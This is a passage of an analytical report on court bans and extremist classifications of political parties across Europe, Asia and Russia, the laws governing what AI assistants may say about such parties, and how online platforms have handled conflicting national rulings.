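Refah complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which reviews whether members of the Council of Europe respect the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2001 the court upheld the dissolution by four votes to three. The dissenters considered it disproportionate and noted that Refah was the fifteenth party that Turkey's Constitutional Court had dissolved in recent times. Two years later, the Grand Chamber of seventeen judges upheld the dissolution unanimously. Until the Refah case, the court had always ruled against Turkey in such cases, which mostly involved parties accused of threatening national unity, according to the database Law and Pluralism.

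### The Strasbourg test

The Grand Chamber set out its approach in the European Court of Human Rights' *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003). A party may campaign to change the law, and even the constitution, on two conditions. Its methods must be legal and democratic, and the change itself must be compatible with fundamental democratic principles. When a state dissolves a party for breaking these conditions, the judges look at three points:

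1. whether plausible evidence shows that the risk to democracy is sufficiently imminent
2. whether the acts and speeches of leaders and members can be attributed to the party as a whole
3. whether those acts and speeches give a clear picture of a society that the party wants and that is incompatible with democracy

They then ask whether the penalty is proportionate. Only "convincing and compelling reasons" can justify restricting a party, and dissolution is reserved for the most serious cases.

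In Refah's case, the judges found the danger imminent because the party might soon govern alone. A poll in January 1997 had put its support at 38% and projected that it could reach 67% about four years later. The judges held that a state need not wait for a party to seize power and start carrying out its plans. They attributed Erbakan's words to the party because a chairman speaks for it unless he makes clear that he doesn't. They also attributed other elected members' remarks to the party, because it had not distanced itself from those remarks and had later put some of the members forward for important posts.

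On the third point, the court reasoned that separate legal systems would discriminate by giving people rights according to their religion and not as individuals. It also held that sharia is incompatible with democracy, and that Refah's leaders had left open whether they might use force. As for the penalty, only five of Refah's 157 members of parliament lost their seats.

The finding that the danger was imminent is the weakest part of this reasoning. A four-year projection from a single poll is thin support for dissolving a country's largest party, and the judges conceded that some polls are unreliable. One of them, Anatoly Kovler, agreed with the result but thought the court's statements about religion were too sweeping.

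The dissolution did not keep the movement out of power for long. The Constitutional Court dissolved Refah's successor, the Virtue Party, in 2001. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Refah's former mayor of Istanbul, then co-founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which won the election of November 2002, three months before the Grand Chamber ruled. In 2008 six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to dissolve the AKP as well, one short of the required majority, and the court cut the party's state funding instead. Defenders of the ban can point out that Erdoğan has since concentrated power in his own hands. Critics can reply that decades of bans did nothing to prevent this and gave his supporters good reason to distrust the courts.

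### Spain: Batasuna

Batasuna was a radical left-wing Basque party that wanted independence from Spain. The armed group ETA had the same goal and killed 857 people in some 3,000 attacks, according to Spain in English (2024). In June 2002 the Spanish parliament passed a law that lets the government or the public prosecutor ask a special chamber of the Supreme Court to dissolve a party. The party can then appeal to the Constitutional Court.

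The Basque regional government challenged the law, arguing that it introduced militant democracy. The Constitutional Court agreed that Spain's constitution has no place for a militant democracy in which parties must positively accept the existing order, but upheld the law because it concerns conduct. A Spanish party may pursue any aim that the criminal law does not forbid, including the break-up of Spain, by democratic means. Judges can dissolve it only for repeated and serious acts, such as political support for terrorism. In Germany, by contrast, a party's aims can be grounds for a ban if it is working towards them and has some prospect of success.

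The Supreme Court dissolved Batasuna and its forerunner, Herri Batasuna, in March 2003, having found that they were instruments of ETA's strategy. The European Court of Human Rights' *Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009) reviews the evidence:

- Party leaders headed a demonstration at which people shouted "long live ETA military".
- A Batasuna member of the Basque parliament said in an interview that ETA was conscious of the need to use every means possible to confront the state.
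- Towns run by the party made ETA terrorists honorary citizens.
- The party repeatedly refused to condemn ETA's attacks.

Batasuna disputed the evidence incident by incident. It said that some findings relied only on newspaper reports, that others concerned people who did not speak for the party, and that a court had acquitted one of its leaders over remarks now used against it. It also complained that parliament had written the law specifically to get rid of it, and that the law offered no penalty milder than dissolution.

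The Strasbourg judges upheld the ban. They considered the incidents together, as parts of a strategy. They agreed that refusing to condemn violence can amount to tacit support when terrorism has gone on for more than thirty years and every other party has condemned it, but stressed that this refusal was not the only ground for the ban. In 2013 the court also upheld the dissolution of another Basque party, which had collaborated with Batasuna politically and economically, according to Law and Pluralism's *Eusko Abertzale Ekintza*.

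ETA ended its armed campaign in 2011 and dissolved in 2018. Batasuna's political heirs founded a new party, Sortu, which the Supreme Court refused to register. Fifteen months later the Constitutional Court legalised it by six votes to five, according to the European Free Alliance, a group of regionalist parties. Sortu now leads the coalition EH Bildu, which tied for first place in the 2024 Basque election with 27 seats. Batasuna had never won more than 14, according to the Centre on Constitutional Change.

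This case shows an advantage of judging parties by their conduct. Once the movement had given up its support for ETA, it could return to politics still seeking independence, whereas a party banned for its aims has to give them up. The case does not prove that the ban helped to end the violence, since the police were weakening ETA at the same time.

### The Venice Commission's guidelines

The Venice Commission, an advisory body of constitutional lawyers at the Council of Europe, would allow bans in fewer cases than the Strasbourg court. Its *Guidelines on the Prohibition and Dissolution of Political Parties and Analogous Measures* (1999) allow a state to dissolve a party only if the party uses or advocates violence to overthrow the democratic constitutional order. Peaceful advocacy of constitutional change is not enough. Under the guidelines, a government should also consider, before going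 to court, whether the party is really dangerous and whether a less radical measure would prevent the danger.

The *Guidelines on Political Party Regulation* (2020), from the Venice Commission and the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE/ODIHR), add that an independent court must always make the decision to dissolve a party. They also say that a state should not dissolve a party for being regional, religious or unpopular, or for isolated acts by its members. But the 2020 edition also adopts the position from *Refah* that a party can lose its protection by pursuing undemocratic aims through legal means.

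The two approaches differ on a party that plans to win an election peacefully and then abolish elections. The 1999 guidelines would protect it until it turned to violence. Under *Refah*, a state could act once the danger was imminent. Loewenstein wrote his articles about this kind of party. A rule limited to violence would not have stopped Hitler's appointment as chancellor, although the Nazis were violent enough to fall under it long before then.

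Even a party's links to violence do not always justify banning it. In 2016 the Strasbourg court reviewed Turkey's dissolution of the Democratic Society Party, a Kurdish party that had failed to distance itself from statements that could be read as indirect support for terrorism. The judges accepted that there could be a pressing social need to act on this failure, but found dissolution unjustified because the statements had a limited impact on public order.

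### South Korea and Thailand

South Korea and Thailand are outside the Strasbourg system, and in both countries a constitutional court has dissolved an elected party.

The Unified Progressive Party was a left-wing South Korean party that won about 10% of the vote in 2012. The next year, prosecutors charged one of its members of parliament, Lee Seok-ki, over a meeting at which participants discussed sabotaging infrastructure if war broke out with North Korea. The government of President Park Geun-hye then asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve the whole party. The court did so in December 2014, by eight votes to one. The majority concluded that the party's leading faction secretly sought North Korean-style socialism and was prepared to use violence, and that this posed a concrete danger in a country still technically at war. The party's five remaining members of parliament lost their seats.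 The dissenting judge argued that the majority had attributed the views of a few people to tens of thousands of members.

A month later, the Supreme Court upheld Lee's conviction for inciting an insurrection but cleared him of conspiracy. It found too little proof that the secret revolutionary organisation described by prosecutors existed. If the Constitutional Court had waited a few weeks, it would have had this more cautious account of the central incident. In 2015 the United Nations Human Rights Committee expressed concern about the dissolution and urged the country to use the measure with the utmost restraint. Former members later helped to build the Progressive Party, which won three seats in the 2024 parliamentary election.

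Thailand's Move Forward Party came first in the 2023 election with 151 of 500 seats. It had promised to soften the law against insulting the monarchy, which carries up to fifteen years in prison for each offence. Senators selected by the leaders of the 2014 coup helped keep its candidate from becoming prime minister. In January 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that the campaign to change the law was an attempt to overthrow "the democratic regime with the King as head of state". In August the court dissolved the party and barred eleven of its executives from politics for ten years. The party's remaining members of parliament regrouped as the People's Party within days.

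In Thailand, the party's aims were public, because it had proposed its reform in a bill and campaigned on it. Under the Strasbourg test, proposing a milder penalty for a speech offence would count as a peaceful attempt to change the law, since it involves neither violence nor a plan to end democracy. The Thai court reached its decision by treating the legal protection of the monarchy as part of democracy itself.

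### Romania: an annulled election

Romania's courts stopped a presidential election and excluded the candidate who had won the first round, without banning a party. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had little support in the polls, came first on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated TikTok campaign in Georgescu's favour and suggested that a foreign state was involved. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the final round, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. It found that undeclared money and social media manipulation had distorted the vote and given one candidate an unfair advantage.

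In March 2025 the electoral bureau rejected Georgescu's candidacy in the new election. It reasoned that someone whose conduct had led to the annulment could not be trusted with a president's duty to defend democracy, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. Another far-right candidate, George Simion, won the first round in May but lost the second to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest. In September prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot to cause unrest after the annulment, but he denies it.

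The annulment concerned the fairness of the election, not Georgescu's opinions, so an assistant that told users Romania had found him to be an extremist would misreport the annulment. His later exclusion comes closer to a judgment about a candidate's attitude to democracy.

The argument for the court's decision is that it could not have repaired a rigged presidential election after the winner took office. Objections are mostly about evidence, because the declassified documents were short and left out much of what outsiders would have needed to check them. In an urgent report of January 2025, the Venice Commission advised that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone, and should annul them on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances. Georgescu's complaint to Strasbourg failed on technical grounds, because the Convention's right to free elections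 covers legislatures and, as the Venice Commission's *The Status of, and the Measures Concerning, Successor Parties of Political Parties* (2026) notes, does not extend to presidential elections.

### Russia and Hong Kong: the same legal form

In June 2021 a Moscow court declared the Anti-Corruption Foundation, set up by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, an extremist organisation. The foundation investigated the wealth of senior officials. Prosecutors argued that it was creating the conditions for a change to the constitutional order "under the guise of liberal slogans". The judge closed the hearing to the public because part of the file was secret, and another court rejected the appeal that August. Days before the ruling, with a parliamentary election due in September, President Putin had signed a law barring leaders and supporters of extremist organisations from standing, even for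 activities that predated the designation. Navalny was sentenced to nineteen years for extremism in 2023 and died in prison the next year.

In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist at the request of the justice ministry. No organisation of that name exists, so nobody appeared in its defence, and the judge refused to let activists take part. The court held a closed hearing and did not publish its reasons. Because the movement has no defined membership, officials can accuse almost anyone of belonging to it. Courts have since given people several days in jail for displaying a rainbow, and organisers face up to ten years in prison.

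Both decisions used a definition of extremism that does not require violence. In 2022 the Strasbourg court criticised the law for this when it ruled that Russia had violated the Convention by banning the Jehovah's Witnesses, a pacifist religious group. Russia left the Convention that September and does not carry out the court's judgments.

In 2018 Hong Kong banned a political party for the first time since the end of British rule. The security secretary outlawed the Hong Kong National Party, which wanted independence, on grounds of national security. The party appealed to the chief executive and her advisers, who rejected the appeal. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, and prosecutors used it against 47 democrats who had organised or joined an unofficial primary election. They planned to win a majority in the legislature and veto the budget until the chief executive resigned,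 which the city's Basic Law allowed for. The judges nevertheless held that the plan was a conspiracy to subvert state power, and that subversion by "unlawful means" did not have to involve violence. Forty-five of the defendants went to prison for between four and ten years.

The Hong Kong trial was more open than the Russian ones. It lasted months, the judges gave long written reasons, and they acquitted two defendants. It would pass a test that required only a public trial with a reasoned judgment.

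Moldova and Georgia, both former Soviet republics, have passed similar-looking laws that allow courts to dissolve a party for succeeding one already banned. Moldova adopted its rules after elections marked by illegal funding, vote-buying and Russian interference. In March 2026, the Venice Commission accepted that the state may stop a banned party from returning under a new name. But it advised that judges should weigh all the signs of continuity together and require proof that the new party is continuing its predecessor's anti-democratic conduct. It also said that making dissolution the only possible penalty would be disproportionate.

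In Georgia, the ruling party Georgian Dream has given the Constitutional Court just 14 days to decide on a new party deemed similar to a banned one, according to Transparency International Georgia, an anti-corruption group. Former members of a banned party are barred from politics altogether, and the law does not specify how many of them another party can accept before risking a ban itself. Under Moldova's rules, such links no longer count after three to five years.

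### A checklist for sound judgments

These cases suggest six things to check before trusting an official finding of extremism:

- **Independent court.** A court that does not answer to the government makes the decision, or can overturn it. The best evidence is its record. Spain's Constitutional Court legalised Sortu, and a Cologne court suspended the AfD's label.
- **Published evidence.** Outsiders can read the evidence and the reasons. This exposes weak cases even when the judges are not independent.
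- **Violence or the end of democracy.** The legal test requires one or the other. Criticising officials, offending a religion or seeking independence peacefully does not count.
- **Appeal.** The accused can take part in the proceedings and challenge the result before different judges.
- **Proportionate effect.** The penalty is no heavier than the danger requires, and leaves ordinary supporters their political rights.
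- **International review.** A court outside the country can examine the case.

The items are not equally important. The third most clearly distinguishes Spain from Russia, and it is the hardest to fake because a government has to show what the accused did or planned. Whether a country is subject to international review depends largely on geography. South Korea and the United States belong to no regional court that could hear these cases, but that alone is no reason to distrust their judgments.

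| Case | Independent court | Published evidence | Violence or end of democracy | Appeal | Proportionate effect | International review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batasuna, Spain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, given ETA's killings | Ban upheld | Sound |
| AfD as "confirmed extremist", Germany | Agency decides, courts review | Partly | Yes | Yes, label suspended | Surveillance, no ban | Possible later | Doubtful |
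| Refah, Turkey | Partly | Yes | Partly | None in Turkey | Disputed | Ban upheld | Doubtful |
| Unified Progressive Party, South Korea | Yes | Yes | Partly | None | Disputed | No court | Doubtful |
| Georgescu's exclusion, Romania | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Disputed | Complaint over the annulment inadmissible | Doubtful |
| Antifa Ost, United States | Executive decides, limited review | Little | Yes, violence | Limited | Disputed | No court | Doubtful |
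| Move Forward, Thailand | Disputed | Yes | No | None | No | No court | Unsound |
| Anti-Corruption Foundation, Russia | No | No | No | On paper | No | Russia ignores it | Unsound |
| "International LGBT movement", Russia | No | No | No | No | No | No court | Unsound |
| 47 democrats, Hong Kong | Government selects the judges | Yes | No | Yes, before judges selected the same way | No | No court | Unsound |

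Half of the cases are doubtful, for different reasons. Courts are still reviewing the AfD's label, and the main judgment may settle the matter. The ban on Refah passed the most demanding review available, but the Turkish court had changed the rules a week before its decision, and the case that the party was dangerous depended partly on a poll. In South Korea, it is unclear whether one faction's plans justified dissolving the whole party. In Romania, the evidence may have been strong, but the public saw too little of it.

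The case against Antifa Ost is doubtful for the opposite reason to the case against Refah. German courts have proved that some of its members were violent, but the American procedure added little that an outsider can check. The checklist measures how much confidence a finding deserves. It cannot establish whether a party is extremist, because a conclusion can be right or wrong whether or not the procedure was proper.

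It also doesn't determine whether an assistant should mention a finding. A user in Moscow who asks about wearing a rainbow badge urgently needs to know about the Supreme Court's ruling, however unsound it is. But the assistant should not repeat the word "extremist" as if the ruling had shown the label to be accurate.

### Who would apply it

The company that develops an AI assistant would normally have to fill in the table. Its staff would need to read judgments in many languages and keep the entries up to date, since the AfD's status alone has changed several times in seven years. They would also have to say which countries' courts are independent. A government that was rated poorly could threaten the company's business there. The company would also have to rate its own government, including the State Department if it is American, and large government contracts would give it an interest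 in being lenient.

The model could apply the checklist itself in each conversation. The developer would then not need an official list of trustworthy states, but the answers might vary from one user to the next, and outsiders could not easily see or contest the reasoning. An outside panel of lawyers from several countries would be more credible, although the developer would probably choose and pay its members.

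Developers can reduce the problem by relying on existing assessments by international bodies. For Council of Europe members, Strasbourg judgments and Venice Commission opinions cover many of the disputed cases, and UN committees have commented on some of the others. But these bodies often take years, while an assistant has to answer questions about a ban on the day it happens. Refah, for example, was dissolved in 1998, and its supporters waited five years for the final ruling.

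## What does the law require of an assistant?

German law lets an AI company decide almost freely what its assistant says about a party classified as extremist. The criminal code restricts the symbols and propaganda of banned organisations and punishes incitement by anyone, but a classification by the intelligence service creates no duty for the company. EU law adds a duty to examine risks to elections. In the United States, the federal government wants the models it buys to be ideologically neutral. China and Russia give companies much less freedom, and Russian courts can fine people who search for extremist material.

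### Banned symbols and incitement in Germany

Section 86 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to spread the propaganda of certain organisations, and section 86a makes it a crime to spread their symbols or use them in public. The maximum penalty for either is three years in prison. According to the English translation in juris' *Criminal Code* (1998), both sections cover:

- parties that the Federal Constitutional Court has declared unconstitutional
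- associations under a final ban for opposing the constitutional order or international understanding
- former National Socialist organisations
- groups on the EU's terrorist list

A party that the intelligence service has merely classified belongs to none of these groups.

A banned party's leaflet counts as propaganda only if its content attacks the free democratic basic order or international understanding, so an old leaflet about bus fares would not count. The law treats symbols more strictly because the rule on them has a different aim. According to the Bundestag paper *Drucksache 18/8089* (2018), it is meant to stop banned organisations from reviving and the public from getting used to their emblems. Symbols include flags, uniforms, slogans and greetings, as well as anything similar enough to be mistaken for one.

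Slogans cause the most difficulty. In *3 StR 228/09* (2009), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, held that a Nazi slogan translated into another language is not a banned symbol, and neither is the name of a banned association by itself. But in *2 BvR 2202/08* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court saw no constitutional problem in treating "die Fahnen hoch" ("raise the flags") as a banned symbol, although the Nazi anthem has "flag" in the singular. An assistant could therefore lawfully print a slogan in English that might be a crime to print in German.

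Section 130 covers incitement and applies regardless of the speaker's party or organisation. It punishes people who stir up hatred or call for violence against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group in a way that could disturb the public peace. It also punishes public denial of Nazi genocide and the glorification of Nazi rule.

The rules on propaganda and symbols do not apply to civic education, art, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, or similar purposes. The same exception applies to most of section 130, but not to the basic offence of incitement. Using a symbol is also lawful if the person using it plainly opposes what it stands for. *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen*, by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, gives the example of goods for the punk scene that show the symbol clearly crossed out. Some legal writers infer that irony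 may not be plain enough, which makes requests for satire difficult for an assistant.

These offences are hard to apply to AI companies because German criminal law punishes people, not companies, and normally only for intentional acts. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody at the company knew that such answers were likely and accepted them. Prosecution is harder still if that person acted from abroad. In *3 StR 88/14* (2017), the BGH cleared a man of using banned symbols on one count because he had posted the swastikas from the Czech Republic. The offence now covers symbols posted from abroad that people can see in Germany, but only if the offender is German or makes a living in Germany. An engineer in San Francisco usually meets neither condition. A user in Germany who publishes the assistant's output is much easier to prosecute.

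### A logo, a slogan and a programme

Suppose a user asks for the logo of the Socialist Reich Party, which the Federal Constitutional Court banned in 1952. The teaching exception protects a teacher who wants it for a worksheet about the ban. Someone who wants to print it on stickers for a rally is preparing a crime, because section 86a also covers producing such material for distribution. The picture is the same in both cases, so the assistant has to judge the purpose from the conversation. If the purpose is unclear, it can explain the party's history and describe the logo without drawing it.

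The flag of the PKK, the banned Kurdish separatist organisation, raises the same problem, but the logo of Die Heimat does not, because the Court cut off the party's funding without banning it. A filter that blocked the emblems of all "extremist" groups would remove lawful material, while one that checked only for banned parties would miss the PKK flag.

The second user wants a slogan of the AfD, a party that is classified as extremist but legal. The assistant may supply it, unless it is also a slogan of a banned organisation. In 2024 a court in Halle twice fined Björn Höcke, the AfD's leader in Thuringia, for using "Alles für Deutschland" ("Everything for Germany"), a slogan of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force. The AfD's own status was irrelevant. Supporters have since chanted "Alice für Deutschland", a pun on the first name of the party's co-leader, Alice Weidel. The pun is a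 harder case because judges have to decide whether it is too close to the original.

Disputes of this kind also arise over speech from outside the right. Verfassungsblog's *Signs and Symbols* (2023) criticised section 86a in connection with the slogan "From the River to the Sea" and a pro-Palestinian demonstration in Berlin. In November 2023 the interior ministry listed the slogan as a symbol of Hamas, and German courts then disagreed about whether people could use it. An assistant that gave a firm answer either way would have overstated how clear the law was.

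An assistant may lawfully summarise the AfD's programme, whether or not it mentions the classification. It may even summarise a banned party's programme for someone who wants to understand it, because the law exempts civic education and research. It could breach section 130 only if it went beyond reporting and incited hatred in its own words.

Helping to write the AfD campaign speech from the first section is also lawful, as long as the speech contains nothing illegal. Under the party privilege in the criminal code, a party that the Constitutional Court has not declared unconstitutional cannot be a "criminal organisation", so helping it is not the crime of supporting one. Once the Court has banned a party, helping to keep it going can bring up to five years in prison.

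### What EU law adds

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, does not separately define extremism. Content is illegal under the Act if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so an emblem banned in Germany can be illegal content there. A national court or authority with the necessary powers can order a provider to act against a specific item, and the provider must report what it did. The order must give reasons and cover no more territory than necessary. Such orders work well for a post with a fixed address, but an assistant writes a new answer each time. The Act also rules out any general duty to monitor what users store or send.

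Very large services have additional duties. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It was the first language model to receive that status. OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public security, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Fines can reach 6% of global turnover.

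Before the decision, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that a chatbot can count as a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", and ChatGPT does this whenever it searches the web. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) considered the decision defensible and expected other chatbots with similar search functions to be classified the same way once they have enough users. But he pointed out that the DSA was designed for services that spread other people's content, whereas a chatbot also writes its own.

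It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the new duties, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. On that reading, OpenAI would have to assess the risks of a web search for the AfD's programme, but perhaps not those of voting advice that ChatGPT gives from memory, where deference could do more harm. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) saw a case for a wider reading, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which may include the chat function. They put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search at 159.1 million, which is only part of its user base there.

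Even on the wider reading, the DSA would not specify how far OpenAI must defer to a classification. OpenAI would have to look for errors in what ChatGPT tells voters about a party's status and reduce them proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. An assistant can meet that duty without adopting anyone's view of the party. The designation also lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI, as Vermeulen and Lemoine noted. That data could help outsiders check whether ChatGPT treats parties alike.

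The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, has even less to do with political opinions. It contains no duty of political neutrality and no rule about how to describe a party. It treats systems *intended* to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, but the detailed duties for those systems do not apply yet. A general assistant is not normally built for that purpose, though a voting-advice tool that steered people towards or away from a party might be. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and requires developers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks. The Next Web listed the priority risks as nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. A slanted summary of a party programme is far from any of these, unless it is part of a campaign to manipulate people.

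### American pressure in the other direction

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance that carries out the order, quotes the second principle, under which developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user has asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

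The order binds agencies as customers and does not regulate what a company offers the public. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for more, including political bias test results and details of any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. The agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

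Neither principle mentions foreign parties. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had described the order as aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion. An assistant that reports the German finding with its author and date should have no difficulty complying with the order. An assistant that calls the AfD extremist as its own verdict (level 3 on the scale of deference) runs more risk, because an agency could see this as a built-in partisan judgment. A special setting for German users would not break the rule, but the vendor might have to disclose it.

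American officials have been much blunter about the AfD itself. When the German intelligence service upgraded the party to "confirmed extremist" in May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the decision "tyranny in disguise". Vice President JD Vance accused German bureaucrats of trying to destroy the country's most popular party. The German foreign ministry replied that this was democracy and that the decision followed an independent investigation that courts could review.

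The administration has also acted against European speech rules. In August 2025, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws could break American consumer protection law. In December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reported that the US government was also preparing a trade investigation of the kind that had led to tariffs on China.

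None of this forbids an American company from mentioning a German classification. But a global rule is riskier than a local one, because Ferguson warned about restrictions that affect Americans.

American law gives companies a reason to defer to the government's list of foreign terrorist groups, because the ban on "material support" for those groups also covers services. An American company could be in legal trouble if it helped a customer it knew was writing propaganda under the direction of Antifa Ost, the German network listed in 2025. It would not face that risk for helping the AfD, which is not listed. The company may still explain what Antifa Ost is and discuss whether the listing was justified, because giving information about the group does not count as supporting it.

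### China and Russia

China's interim measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their services must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism, damages the country's image or promotes extremism. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. Providers must also act against users who use the service to break the law, and report them. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms.

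A February 2024 technical standard turned these duties into tests. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics. The model's answers must also be acceptable to the state. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

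Under these rules, an assistant could not give a neutral account of the case for Hong Kong's independence without putting its provider at risk. The measures require both level 3 and level 5, because the service must present the official position as correct and withhold what contradicts it. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this conflict by not offering their assistants in mainland China.

Russia regulates both publishers and readers. Media that mention an organisation banned as extremist must say that it is banned. This rule makes level 2 a legal requirement, and it covers Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation as well as violent groups. Since 1 September 2025, Russia can also fine people for deliberately searching for or accessing extremist material online, including through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. The fine is 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, roughly 40 to 60 dollars. The offence mainly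 concerns works on a justice ministry list of more than 5,000 entries, ranging from Nazi texts to Jehovah's Witness literature.

Officials said that ordinary browsing would not be punished and that the police would have to prove intent, but a typed request to an assistant is good evidence of intent if the police obtain it. A user who asks the assistant to find and quote a listed book may be at risk. Asking what the Anti-Corruption Foundation is should be safe, because the offence concerns listed material and not the organisation's name.

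A provider that ignored Russian law altogether could therefore get its users into legal trouble. It could instead warn a user in Russia before fetching a listed text and let the user decide. Refusing to supply the text would also protect the user, but it would help enforce the censorship.

### What the provider still decides

A provider in Germany that has complied with the laws on banned symbols and incitement and met its EU duties still has to make most of the decisions set out in the first section, such as when to mention the AfD's classification and whether to write campaign speeches. An exception for legal compliance, such as the one in OpenAI's published rules, settles very few of them.

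German law would probably let an AI company treat AfD supporters worse than other users. Germany's anti-discrimination statute does not prohibit businesses from treating customers unequally because of their political opinions. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that a hotel could turn away the chairman of the NPD because of his politics, but had to honor a stay it had already confirmed. Contracts can therefore limit a company's freedom, and courts have sometimes ordered large platforms to restore a party's account. It is uncertain whether a paying subscriber could sue if an assistant deliberately wrote them a weak campaign speech.

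The company has less freedom over facts. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim that Campact, a left-leaning campaign group, was funded by taxpayers. A party could bring a similar case if an assistant misstated the party's legal status. German law normally protects "The AfD is extremist" as an opinion, but "The federal service currently classifies the AfD as confirmed extremist" is a factual claim that has been false since February 2026.

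The provider also decides whether to apply a local rule in other countries. It can refuse to draw the Socialist Reich Party's emblem only for users in Germany, or it can refuse everyone so that it doesn't have to determine where users are. German law does not require the second option, which would deny the emblem to people in countries where it is legal.

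## How have online platforms handled conflicting national judgments?

When a state has ordered large online platforms to block something, they have often blocked it only in that state. They also enforce their own rules worldwide. Meta's rules apply the American government's terrorist lists to Facebook and Instagram users in every country, but do not do the same for a German classification.

### Yahoo and the Nazi memorabilia

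Yahoo, an early web portal, ran a French site at Yahoo.fr and an English one at Yahoo.com. Users offered Nazi memorabilia and books such as *Mein Kampf* on the English site's auction pages, according to Internet Library's case summaries. The sales were legal in the United States, but displaying Nazi objects for sale was a crime in France, where people could also open Yahoo.com. In 2000 the anti-racist organisation LICRA and a union of Jewish students sued Yahoo in Paris.

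Yahoo said it could not tell which visitors were French. The judge asked three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of users in France by their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked people to declare their nationality. In November 2000 he gave the company three months to block French users from the Nazi objects, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day it missed the deadline.

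Yahoo asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. A district judge did so in 2001 on free speech grounds, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 2004. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Judge Warren Ferguson wrote in the majority opinion that a company profiting from a worldwide audience cannot expect protection from the costs. Eleven judges then reheard the case and dismissed it in January 2006 by six votes to five. *Internet jurisdiction again* (2006) explained that three of the six thought the court had no jurisdiction over the French organisations, while the other three thought the dispute was not ready for a decision.

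By then little remained in dispute, because early in 2001 Yahoo had banned most Nazi and Ku Klux Klan items from its auctions for users everywhere, though it denied that the French order was the reason. The judges also thought it "extremely unlikely" that Yahoo's American operations would face a penalty, according to EDRi's *French anti-hate groups win case against Yahoo* (2006).

The American courts therefore never settled whose law governed the site. Yahoo decided in practice, and American collectors lost a market that was legal in their own country. The French judge had only asked Yahoo to keep out people in France, but a company that wants one rule for everybody has an incentive to choose the strictest one.

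### Twitter's visible block

In January 2012 Twitter announced a tool for withholding content in a single country. It first used the tool that October, against Besseres Hannover, a neo-Nazi group that the German authorities had banned on 25 September. The police asked Twitter to block the group's account. Twitter blocked it in Germany but left it visible in other countries, according to The Express Tribune's *Twitter blocks neo-Nazi group's messages in Germany* (2012).

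Twitter also made the block easy to notice. DW's *No more tweets for neo-Nazis* (2012) reported that the account still showed up on the site and that the company posted a link to the police request. Twitter's general counsel, Alex Macgillivray, wrote that it was "good to have tools to do it narrowly & transparently", according to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter Censors Nazi Account For German Users* (2012).

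On the scale of deference, Twitter was at level 5 in Germany and level 0 everywhere else. Because it was acting on a formal ban, it did not have to decide whether the group was extremist, and anyone who disagreed with the ban knew which authority to blame. This approach does not work for a party like the AfD, which intelligence services classify but which is not banned.

### How far one country's order can reach

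When platforms geoblock content, they assume that an order applies only within the jurisdiction that issued it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that assumption twice in autumn 2019.

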